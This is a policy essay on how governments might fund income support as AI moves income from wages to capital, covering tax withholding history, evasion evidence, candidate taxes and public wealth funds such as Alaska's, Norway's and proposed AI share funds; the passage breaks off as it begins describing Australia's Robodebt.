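A new scheme for sharing income could be national or local. Local control lets one state try something first and others copy it. New Jersey, for example, built a shorter application form for unemployment benefit, and the Labor Department published the code for everyone to use. But somebody has to maintain every local system between crises. A later government can centralise a local scheme fairly quickly if it also takes over the cost, as in 1974. American unemployment insurance would be harder to centralise because each state has its own fund, each employer has its own tax rate, and employers with low rates would object. A government that wants local offices could still make the benefit formula and payment software national from the start.

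A benefit could pay everyone the same amount or link payments to past wages. A flat payment is easier to start, and a later parliament can add a wage-linked part if someone has kept the wage records. Records that were discarded or never collected are hard to recreate. Switching from wage-linked to flat payments needs no new information, but it means either cutting payments to people who had higher wages or raising everyone else's to match.

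How hard it is to change a benefit depends on how long people have been building up rights to it. Pierson compares American Social Security with a British wage-linked pension that began in 1978. Margaret Thatcher's government cut the British pension heavily in 1986, when few people had retired on it. President Reagan could make only modest changes to Social Security, which by then was half a century old and supported tens of millions of people.

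The third choice is between a contributory scheme and a universal one. People who have contributed feel they have bought their benefit, which protects it well but makes it very hard to redesign. A universal payment would also have many defenders, but none could claim to have earned a larger share than their neighbours. Parliament could raise or cut the rate for everyone at once.

A contributory, wage-linked benefit that lasts for life is therefore the hardest of these to undo, and AI would make it odd to lock in. A worker who lost a $1,500-a-week job in 2028 might still be drawing a benefit based on that wage in 2060, while a neighbour who left school in 2029 and never found work got the minimum. A wage-linked supplement that ended after a year or two would give the first worker time to adjust without tying incomes for the next 30 years to the last wages anyone earned.

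## Collecting revenue when wages shrink

In 1939, about 4 million Americans owed federal income tax. By 1945, more than 42 million did, and federal revenue had risen from about 7 per cent of national output to about 20 per cent. Congress had cut exemptions and raised rates to pay for the war, but the government could collect from so many people only because employers began withholding the tax from wages in 1943.

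### How employers became tax collectors

Americans used to pay income tax in instalments during the year after they earned the income. People with savings could manage this, but it was much harder for factory workers who had already spent their pay. In October 1942 Congress passed a "Victory tax" of 5 per cent on income above $624 a year, and employers began withholding it from wages in January 1943. On 9 June President Roosevelt signed the Current Tax Payment Act, which extended withholding to the ordinary income tax, and deductions began on 1 July.

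Employers could start so soon because they had been deducting the Social Security payroll tax since January 1937. They already had payroll clerks and tax numbers and filed regular returns, and most of their workers had numbers too. Employers had none of this when the income tax law of 1913 made them withhold tax from larger salaries. Firms complained about the work, and Congress dropped the rule in 1917.

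The 1943 Act also copied Social Security's gaps, leaving out the farm workers and domestic servants whom the 1935 Act had excluded. For most employees, withholding began about three weeks after the Act became law, but it didn't reach farm wages until 1990, 47 years later. A household that employs a cleaner still doesn't have to withhold income tax.

Reaching political agreement took longer than the administrative work. Anyone moving to the new system in 1943 would have owed tax on both 1942 and 1943 wages at once. In 1942 Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store, proposed that the government forgive a year's tax, which would have saved people with high incomes large sums. After months of argument, Congress cancelled three-quarters of the smaller of the two years' bills for most taxpayers.

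### Why wages are hard to hide

Withholding also gives the state a record of each wage from someone other than the worker. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much such records matter. In a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in the sample.

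People had concealed about 0.3 per cent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, and roughly 40 per cent of the income that only they could report. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so total evasion came to around 2 per cent. The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but had no effect on the income they declared that third parties also reported. Danes seem to pay their taxes mostly because third-party reporting makes evasion difficult.

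Auditors rarely find money in foreign accounts, so they undercount tax evasion. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman's *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019) used records leaked from a Swiss bank and a Panamanian law firm to estimate that the richest 0.01 per cent of Scandinavian households evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed.

The same mechanism helps explain why income tax spread. Jensen (2022), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, compared 100 countries and followed the United States from 1870 to 2010 and Mexico from 1960 to 2010. As countries develop, more people further down the income scale work for an employer instead of for themselves, and governments lower the income tax threshold to include them. An earlier version of the paper, Jensen (2019), tested whether this shift to employment caused income tax to expand, using an American state development programme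 of the 1950s and 1960s that lawsuits had delayed in some places. Where the programme raised the share of employees, the state's income tax base and revenue also grew.

If AI moves income from wages to capital, the state loses its best-reported tax base. How much it loses depends on what kind of capital income replaces the wages. The IRS estimated misreporting for 2014 to 2016 at 1 per cent for wages, 6 per cent for income such as interest and dividends, 15 per cent for capital gains and partnership income, and 55 per cent for income with little or no outside reporting, such as the profits of sole traders. Banks and companies report interest and dividend payments but usually withhold no tax from them. If dividends from listed companies replaced wages, they would be nearly as easy to tax. Gains in the value of a private AI company are much harder to tax, because there may be no payment for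 anyone to report until the owner sells.

### What the shift would cost the United States

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the federal budget. It starts from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later, and assumes that Congress does not change policy.

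| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% higher | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 16% higher | 49% lower |
| Jobs are lost and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 16% higher | 49% lower |
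| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 35% higher | 49% lower |

Debt is lower than projected in every scenario, so even the loss of many jobs need not ruin the public finances. But the improvement depends heavily on spending on benefits and services growing more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending falling relative to GDP and only 2 from extra revenue. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending fall this way, because in the past they have kept much of the budget roughly stable as a share of GDP.

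The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but the same effect on debt, because capital income bears less tax. Households in the top fifth paid an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes in 2022. For capital income from AI, Dynan and colleagues assume 15 per cent, which they reach as follows:

1. New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a rate of about 10 per cent, a rough average of 6 per cent for equipment and 21 per cent for buildings.
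2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 per cent. The company pays 21 per cent, and shareholders pay an effective 9 per cent on what is left, because they can put off selling and their heirs escape tax on past gains: 1 − (0.79 × 0.91) = 0.28.
3. If half the income is of each kind, the average is 19 per cent.
4. An allowance for evasion brings it down to 15 per cent.

If income worth 10 per cent of GDP moved from the 25.9 per cent rate to the 15 per cent rate, the government would lose 10 × (0.259 − 0.15), or about 1.1 per cent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, that is $327 billion a year.

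The true loss could be larger or smaller. The 25.9 per cent is an average over everything the top fifth earns, including lightly taxed capital income, so a highly paid lawyer's salary is probably taxed at a higher rate. A low-paid worker's wages may be taxed at a lower one. Dynan and colleagues note that the average income tax rate on low-paid workers might be close to the rate on capital, or even below it, so revenue might hardly change if AI mainly displaced them.

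A generous basic income would add more to the budget gap than the lost revenue would. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, about 15 times the revenue lost in the example. A government could cover a gap of 1 per cent of GDP by adjusting existing taxes, but not a gap of $5 trillion.

### Why some taxes would fade

Growiec and colleagues also use their model to examine which taxes would still reduce inequality as automation advances. They distinguish three stages: AI is only a tool, AI can do some essential tasks alone, and AI can do them all. In the model, labour keeps a lasting share of income until the final stage, when almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots.

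AI software ends up with almost none of the income in any of the three stages. It may earn a lot at first, but because firms can copy it cheaply, production is eventually limited by the supply of people in the first two stages and of hardware in the third. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, therefore loses its base over time. It could still be useful early on, and might reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, because fewer people own AI than own capital.

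A tax on capital income keeps reducing inequality at every stage. Suppose one person receives $10 from capital and another $190. If the state takes half and shares the money equally, they end up with $55 and $145. The gap halves, and the variance, which Growiec and colleagues use to measure inequality, falls to a quarter of its original value. When all income comes from capital, taxing it at rate τ and sharing the revenue equally multiplies the variance by (1 − τ)². Taxes on consumption or energy also reduce inequality, but less, because they don't fall specifically on the most concentrated income.

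This leads to the conclusion that, under full automation, only policies that reach capital or its income have a lasting effect. But full automation is the final stage, and if the middle stage lasted for decades, payroll taxes would keep raising money throughout it.

The United States currently taxes some of this capital very lightly. Chips in a data centre count as equipment, and ordinary returns on equipment are taxed at about 6 per cent.

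### Consumption first, capital later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose that governments rely mainly on taxing consumption as wages shrink. In their view, governments should not rely on taxing AI-owned capital until AI systems themselves absorb much of what the economy makes, for instance by building more data centres.

They prefer consumption taxes at first because a tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages people from investing. A steady consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth at that same rate. With a 25 per cent consumption tax, both rates are 20 per cent. People who live off capital therefore pay too, but only when they spend.

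Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation in the later stage to harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. A different but standard assumption about how people trade present for future consumption raises the best rate to about 11 per cent, so neither figure is much use as a target. They would tax economic rents, meaning returns beyond what an investor needed to go ahead, heavily at both stages. It is hard, however, to tell a rent from a fair reward for taking a risk.

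Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks this order would be a smaller change than it sounds. Most rich countries have a value added tax, and Americans who save through retirement accounts already pay something close to a consumption tax. Governments also tax dividends and profits despite economists' warnings. He suggests they do so partly because these taxes make the whole system seem legitimate, and that reason would be stronger if a small group of owners got enormously rich from AI. In the final version of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood accept that current tax systems are in some ways well placed. Weinzierl also doubts that governments could tax AI systems that humans no longer controlled, which seems right.

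A more serious problem is that a consumption tax can delay most of the revenue. Someone who gains $1 billion from AI shares and spends $10 million would pay $2.5 million under a 25 per cent tax, or 0.25 per cent of the gain. Korinek and Lockwood could reply that the rest stays invested and adds to what the government can tax later, but that would do little to help a government replace people's wages this year.

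Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, arrive at a different order. Their model distinguishes workers whom AI replaces, workers who build it, and workers in other jobs. Early on, even a monopoly AI company's profits are too small to compensate the displaced workers, so the government must also tax the people whose skills AI has made more valuable. Later, profits grow enough that taxing them alone can fund the compensation. The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, which removes the usual objection to taxing high wages. Even so, its result is a good reason to maintain wage withholding, since AI engineers are also paid through payrolls.

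### What each tax would need

| Tax | What officials must measure | Who reports it | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Sales to final customers | Sellers | Unrecorded sales, false refund claims, buying abroad |
| Capital income | Interest, dividends, gains and company profits | Banks, brokers and companies | Putting off sales, moving profits abroad |
| Wealth | The value of everything a person owns | Banks for some assets, owners for the rest | Low valuations, exempt assets, moving away |
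| AI use | Tokens or AI services sold | AI providers | Running models in-house, using foreign providers |
| Computing | Computing time sold, or electricity used | Cloud companies or electricity suppliers | Building private data centres, moving them elsewhere |

A value added tax has some third-party reporting built in. A firm that buys supplies wants an invoice so that it can reclaim the tax, and officials can check that invoice against the seller's return. The check fails at the final sale, because a household can't reclaim the tax.

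Britain started its value added tax about eight months after passing the law in July 1972, and Australia started its own a year after passing the law in July 1999. India took 11 years from the first budget proposal in 2006, mainly because the national government and the states had to agree on how to merge their taxes. India may be the closer comparison for the United States, which has no national value added tax and where most states run their own sales taxes.

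Dynan and colleagues mention exempting moderate amounts of consumption so that the tax falls mainly on large owners of capital. Shops can't apply this exemption at the till because they don't know how much a customer has spent elsewhere. A flat payment to everyone would have much the same effect, and it would use the register of recipients and the payment channels that a basic income needs anyway.

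Raising existing taxes on capital income is the quickest of the other options. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Liscow to raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and to end the rule that wipes out tax on past gains when someone inherits an asset. None of this requires new valuations. But higher rates would discourage some investment, and without international agreement, companies could move profits or activity abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, and the first of them applied it in 2024. But in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups, which include many of the largest AI companies, from the minimum tax's main rules.

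Governments have taken longer to set up new reporting on capital than to change tax rates. Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring brokers to report what customers had paid for their investments, and it took effect in stages from 2011. Without the purchase price, officials can see that someone sold shares for $50,000 but not whether they made a profit. Rich countries approved a common standard for exchanging bank account data in 2014, and the first governments began using it in 2017.

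Withholding tax on capital income has also met more resistance than withholding on wages. In 1982 Congress told American banks and companies to withhold 10 per cent of interest and dividends, starting in July 1983. Banks urged their customers to protest, millions did, and Congress repealed the rule in August 1983. Income tax withholding on wages began in 1943, when employers had already been deducting payroll tax for six years and the country was at war.

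A wealth tax is harder because somebody has to value assets that nobody is selling. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax after 1996 because its constitutional court had ruled it unfair to tax shares at current prices but houses and land at 1964 values. In Britain, Denis Healey became chancellor in 1974 promising a wealth tax, but later wrote that in five years he had not managed to design one worth the trouble. Spain moved much faster, passing an additional tax on large fortunes in December 2022 and collecting it the following July, but it already had a wealth tax to build on.

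Supporters of taxing wealth think the revenue would justify the effort. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that California's billionaires paid only 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. A proposal in the state in 2025 and 2026 was to levy 5 per cent of billionaires' wealth, spread over five years. The same estimates suggest that a permanent tax could raise substantial revenue even if some billionaires left.

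### Taxing AI and computing

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) shows how the choice of what to tax changes what firms do. A charge on each token sold would not cover training new models, and might encourage large customers to run their own. A charge on rented computing time would cover training, but a company that owned its data centres could avoid it unless the law also covered internal use. A tax on data-centre electricity is easier to collect because suppliers already meter the electricity, but it would also fall on computing unrelated to AI. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax on data-centre electricity.

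Legislators could avoid taxing ordinary computing by defining AI, but any definition gives firms a reason to redesign their products to fall outside it. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as an AI developer, and whether electricity for a search engine counts as AI use if the results later help train a model. One suggestion is to classify firms by how they market themselves. That would discourage them from using the term "AI" too broadly, although a firm could presumably avoid the tax by dropping the term.

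Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when households buy them, at least at first. Taxing a hospital's AI software would raise the cost of treating patients and discourage a useful investment. Faivre and Cen are more open to taxing business use, because a business that replaces employees with AI pays less payroll tax, and a charge on the AI could offset that advantage. A tax on household purchases alone would probably bring in little if most spending on AI came from businesses. A normal value added tax would then raise more, because it would apply to the price of whatever those businesses sold, which would include the value of the AI they used.

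Selling permits to build robots and computing capacity, which Growiec and colleagues also discuss, would collect the money before construction. Large data centres are hard to hide, so evasion might be low, but a country acting alone could lose them to other countries. Britain's digital services tax is a fair guide to how long it would take to introduce a charge on digital services without permits. The government announced the tax in October 2018 and applied it from April 2020 to the revenues of a small number of very large companies.

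### Building the reporting before raising the rates

A parliament can raise a tax rate in weeks, but a higher rate raises little from income that officials can't see. If owners hid 40 per cent of their capital income, as Danes did with income that nobody else reported, a 25 per cent tax would raise only as much as a 15 per cent tax on fully reported income. Better reporting can also raise revenue without a rate increase. In the estimate by Dynan and colleagues, evasion accounts for the drop from 19 to 15 per cent. Eliminating it would recover 0.4 per cent of GDP, more than a third of the 1.1 per cent lost in the earlier example, although their allowance for evasion is only a rough assumption.

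Banks and brokers would need to report each person's interest, dividends, sales and purchase prices under the same identifier that the payment register uses. Many already report some of this. Taxing savings income at the bank, as Germany does, can fund a flat payment, but it would not identify people whose capital income is too high to qualify for a means-tested one.

Private companies are the larger gap. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that they hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and that much AI wealth is arising in them. Officials would need to know who ultimately owns each company and what investors last paid for its shares. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring most companies to name their real owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

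Consumption and AI taxes need less information about individuals. Sellers of AI services would have to register wherever their customers live, as many foreign digital companies already do for value added tax. Data centres that share a site with other businesses would need separate meters.

A government short of time could begin with the largest AI companies, because a tax on company profits reaches shareholders without anyone having to identify them. Those companies already produce audited accounts, so their profits are hard to hide altogether. But a company can shift profits to a low-tax country by assigning its models to a subsidiary there and charging its other branches for using them. To spot this, officials would need to see its profits, staff and sales in each country. Large multinationals have had to report these figures in many countries since about 2016, but the reports help only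 if tax offices have enough specialists to challenge them.

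## Acquiring assets for the public

A new tax can bring in money within a year or two, but an investment fund has to grow before it can pay anyone much. Paying $1,000 a year to each of the 340 million people in the United States would cost the government $340 billion annually. A fund that paid out 5 per cent each year would have to hold $6.8 trillion, or $20,000 per person, to cover that.

### How long a fund takes to grow

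Suppose a government invests the same amount, C, at the end of every year and earns a return of r. After n years the fund holds:

Fund = C × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

If the government contributes $200 billion a year and the fund earns 7 per cent annually, the fund reaches $6.8 trillion after about 18 years. By then the government has paid in $3.6 trillion, and investment returns make up the other $3.2 trillion. Paying any dividends before then would delay reaching that total.

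A government that starts late can still reach the target, but it has to pay in far more.

| Years available | Investment needed each year | Total paid in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $200 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 13 | $338 billion | $4.4 trillion |
| 10 | $492 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| 5 | $1,182 billion | $5.9 trillion |

The five-year version would take about 4 per cent of American national output every year. Raising the annual return from 7 to 10 per cent would shorten the 18-year wait only to just under 16 years, whereas doubling the yearly investment to $400 billion would shorten it to less than 12.

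These figures ignore inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, $1,000 paid 18 years from now will buy only what $700 buys today. Reaching a payment worth $1,000 in today's money would take more than 20 years, even if the yearly investment rose with prices.

The government could borrow the $200 billion instead of raising it in tax. Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet on business returns, similar to one the Japanese government has made in recent decades. If the government paid 4 per cent interest and borrowed to cover that too, it would owe $5.1 trillion by year 18, so only $1.7 trillion of the fund would be a net gain. Interest would then cost about $205 billion a year, or about 60 per cent of the $340 billion payout. Dynan and colleagues also warn that budget forecasts would be too optimistic if officials counted the expected returns without allowing for risk.

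### Buying before or after prices rise

Timing matters more for a fund than for a tax. A tax takes the same share of profits whenever it starts, but $100 billion buys 10 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion and only 5 per cent once the company is worth $2 trillion. Investors pay for the profits they expect, so if AI shifts income to owners of capital, share prices will probably rise before most of that income arrives. A government that waited until wages had clearly fallen would have to buy at the higher prices while collecting less tax from wages.

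But other investors also expect AI's gains, and share prices may already reflect them or even overstate them. An early fund would then earn an ordinary return at best. Prices may also fall, as those of AI companies did in autumn 2026. A fund that put its first $200 billion into shares just before they lost a quarter of their value would have $150 billion left.

Even so, shares bought at a fair price could serve as insurance. If AI takes over more work than investors expect, the shares should gain value as people lose wages. If it takes over less, the fund may lose money, but more people will keep their wages. The insurance is imperfect because an ordinary recession hurts both wages and shares, and because the fund is protected only if it owns the companies that gain.

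Much of the gain in an AI company's value may come before the public can buy its shares. A June 2026 report by 2 News, *Philanthropy Anthropic*, valued the AI developer Anthropic at $965 billion, five months before it sold shares on the stock market. A fund limited to listed companies could not have bought Anthropic directly while its value rose to that level, but it could have owned part of it through Amazon and Google. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the prospectus as putting Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent. Dynan and colleagues note that a public fund could invest in private companies itself, as venture capitalists do, but that such a fund would be complicated to run and could suffer prominent losses.

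They suggest that a government might start with modest purchases and scale them up if AI turned out to be very disruptive. The financial risk would be limited as long as the fund was small. Alternatively, a law could start the purchases automatically once capital's share of national income passed a set level. This trigger seems poorly suited to buying stocks, since their prices would probably have risen long before then.

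A government can already claim part of companies' profits through tax, so it needs another reason to own shares. One is that companies work hard to reduce their tax bills to leave more for shareholders. Dynan and colleagues point out that a state that owned shares would benefit from those efforts.

### Alaska and Norway

The two best-known public funds didn't have to buy their way in, because Alaska and Norway already had rights to oil income.

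Alaska received $900 million from an auction of oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In November 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. Officials could invest this principal but not spend it, and the legislature could decide how to use the earnings. The first deposit, in February 1977, was only $734,000.

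In 1980 the legislature set up a corporation to manage the fund, approved a dividend and abolished the state's income tax. The original dividend formula would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. Two recent arrivals sued, and in June 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled the formula unconstitutional. Legislators had an alternative ready, and the state paid each eligible resident $1,000 that year, less than six years after the vote to create the fund.

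For more than three decades the state calculated the dividend as roughly half of the fund's average earnings. It could afford this because oil taxes and royalties paid for most of the government. When legislators asked voters in 1999 whether to use some of the earnings for public services, 83 per cent said no.

Then oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska, which had no income tax or state sales tax, ran a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents got $1,022 each. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that legislators had to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. In 2018 legislators limited withdrawals, which pay for both dividends and services, to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value, but they left the old dividend formula in law. They have not agreed on a new formula, so they argue over the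 amount every year.

*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200, down from a peak of more than $3,200 in 2022. Five per cent of the fund is about $4.6 billion. If about 630,000 people qualify, the dividend takes about a sixth of that. Each extra $1,000 per person would take another $630 million from schools, health care and other services unless the state brought back a tax.

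Norway's parliament passed its fund law in June 1990, 19 years after the country began producing oil. Under the law, the state's net oil income goes into the fund, and money can leave only when parliament approves a transfer to the national budget. In the early 1990s the budget needed all the oil income, so the finance ministry had nothing to deposit until May 1996, when it put in about 2 billion kroner, then roughly $300 million.

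Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, which spreads the country's risk and keeps oil money from overheating a small economy. From 2001 governments followed a guideline of spending about 4 per cent of the fund a year, which was its expected return after inflation. They lowered this to 3 per cent in 2017. By late 2025 the fund held around $2 trillion.

The founders of Alaska's fund fixed how much oil income to save but not how to divide the earnings between residents and the state. By the time the state needed the earnings, residents had been receiving a dividend for 34 years and paying no state income tax. Norwegians never received a separate payment that competed with hospitals and schools for money. Alaska's experience suggests that a new fund should have a rule for dividing its payout before the first dividend goes out, and that a government shouldn't abolish taxes because a fund is doing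 well. A dividend might still help protect a fund politically.

### Skipping the wait

A government can get shares much faster if companies hand them over. In August 2025 the US government took shares in the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion of grants it had already promised, which gave it just under 10 per cent of the company. Officials agreed the deal within weeks. To get $6.8 trillion of shares, a government would have to take them by law or persuade owners to give up far more than anyone has offered.

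On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start with a 5 per cent dividend of more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Dividing 5 per cent of $7 trillion among 340 million people gives $1,029, which matches the estimate.

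Paying that dividend would be harder than it appears, because most large AI companies pay shareholders little or nothing in cash. The fund might have to sell about 5 per cent of its shares each year, which would leave it with fewer than half of them after 14 years. Share prices would have to rise by more than 5 per cent a year to keep the dividend from falling. The senator's office also says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a 25 per cent fall in their price would cut the dividend to $772.

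The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* lists AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as the businesses that count. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business, so that the public got a share of that part only. This could take a long time. When the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, the split came two years after the January 1982 settlement, even though AT&T had agreed to it.

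Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI is like a public resource because companies built it on humanity's collective knowledge. The comparison with Alaska and Norway is limited because private investors already own the AI companies. Many investors would probably challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property. Others might hesitate to finance new companies if they feared a second one-time tax. About seven in ten Americans favoured the 50 per cent transfer in a June survey that Schena cites, but Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The day after the bill was introduced, Columbia Gorge News reported that it had no number, committee or cosponsors. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

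President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration has not set one up. Federal agencies have instead made 30 investments, totalling $27 billion, in companies such as Intel. Schena notes that any income from them goes back to the government without being earmarked for a particular purpose. In June 2026 Trump said he would "look into" a stake in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put AI shares into children's investment accounts.

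In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Brave New Coin reports that AI companies would supply part of the initial money and that the fund would invest in AI developers and the businesses that adopt their products. It would pay the returns directly to citizens. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and it has not committed to contributing anything.

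By July OpenAI was in talks about giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) calls the talks very preliminary. OpenAI wants other developers to do the same. Axios also raises a conflict of interest, because a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial reason not to restrict the release of the company's models.

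Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, but its fund would be private. On 18 October 2026 it announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may, but need not, contribute another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $965 billion, the first 5 per cent would be worth about $48 billion. If the board contributed another 2 per cent after a 50 per cent rise, the 7 per cent stake would be worth $101 billion, so the fund would capture some of the later gains without buying more shares.

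Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. Nobody outside the company has a right to any of the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. Anthropic would own the fund outright, so its board would presumably control it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes for the remaining directors.

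The table uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from a separate Fortune (2026) article. It assumes that every fund would pay out 5 per cent a year to everyone, although Anthropic has promised no such payment.

| Source of shares | Approximate value | Yearly payment per American | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,029 | Introduced, not passed |
| Existing federal stakes | $27 billion | $4 | Owned, but with no payout rule |
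| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $6 | Preliminary talks |
| 5% of Anthropic | $48 billion | $7 | Announced subject to stockholder approval, under company control |

If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up 5 per cent of its shares instead of 50, the fund would start with $700 billion and could pay each person about $103 a year. That would save a government several years of investing, but the government would still need to find about nine-tenths of the $6.8 trillion.

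### One fund or many accounts

The state could hold the shares in a single fund or divide them among individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues note that with a single fund, politicians would have to decide whether to buy foreign and small companies as well as large American ones, and whether to use the fund's votes. Foreign shares would spread the risk but weaken the idea of a national stake in AI. A fund that used its votes could influence how companies behave, as Sanders intends. His bill would give the votes to a seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from names supplied by Congress. Critics would worry about political favouritism and lower returns. A government that wanted only the income could hold non-voting shares, like those that Google, Microsoft and five other companies bought from Anthropic in November.

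Individual accounts can give people very little control or a great deal. In one version that Dynan and colleagues describe, each person gets a claim on the national fund at birth or adulthood, cannot sell or borrow against it, and turns it into a regular income in old age. This version is cheap to run and protects people from bad investments, but they may not feel that they own anything. In another, each new adult gets shares in a broad index fund and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty. They would own the shares outright, but someone who sold a $20,000 stake at 18 would get no dividends from it at 40.

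Neither version helps a 40-year-old who has lost her job and needs money now, unless the account pays a dividend or lets her withdraw some of the capital. Dynan and colleagues mention accounts that people could draw on after specified life events, and losing a job could be one of them.

Accounts also need new capital for each generation. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and giving each a $20,000 stake would cost $72 billion a year. The state could recover most of this if stakes returned to it when people died, but not if families inherited them. A single fund can instead divide its payout among everyone alive that year.

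The United States has begun with small accounts for children. Under a law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, the Treasury deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 if a parent asks for it. Older children can have accounts without the deposit. Families could start adding up to $5,000 a year on 4 July 2026. The money must go into low-fee funds that track American shares, and children generally can't withdraw it until the year they turn 18, which is 2043 for those born in 2025. At a 7 per cent return, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then, enough to pay $170 a year at 5 per cent.

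At that rate the accounts could not replace much of anyone's wages, but the government could use them to distribute other assets. If OpenAI gave up 5 per cent of its shares and the Treasury divided them equally among the country's roughly 73 million children, as might happen under a version of Bessent's idea, each child would get about $580. The 265 million or so adults, including everyone who had already lost a job to AI, would get nothing. Parents have to apply for the accounts, so some of the families who received the relief payments late could also miss out.

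Britain tried to avoid that problem with its Child Trust Fund, which opened in April 2005, 11 months after the law passed. The government sent parents a voucher, usually for £250, and opened an account itself if they did not use it within a year. This gave almost every eligible child an account, but many lost track of theirs. In September 2024 the tax office said more than 670,000 young adults had yet to claim their money. The government had closed the scheme to new children in January 2011, less than six years after it opened.

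A parliament that starts with a single fund can divide it into individual accounts later, once it has a reliable register and a way to reach people. Combining individual accounts into a single fund would be much harder, because the state would have to take back shares that people already owned.

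## Protecting people from errors, misuse and later cuts

Once people live on a state payment, mistakes in calculating it can ruin them, officials can use the records kept to pay it for other purposes, and later governments can cut it. Australia and the Netherlands both let serious mistakes continue for years, even though people could appeal.

### How Robodebt turned yearly pay into false debts

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and Centrelink, the benefits office, bases each payment on that amount. Employers used to give the tax office only a yearly total for each worker. From 2001, Centrelink compared the two sets of figures to find people who had under-reported their pay. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) explains that if someone could not account for a mismatch, staff used to ask the employer or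 bank for fortnightly figures before claiming a debt.

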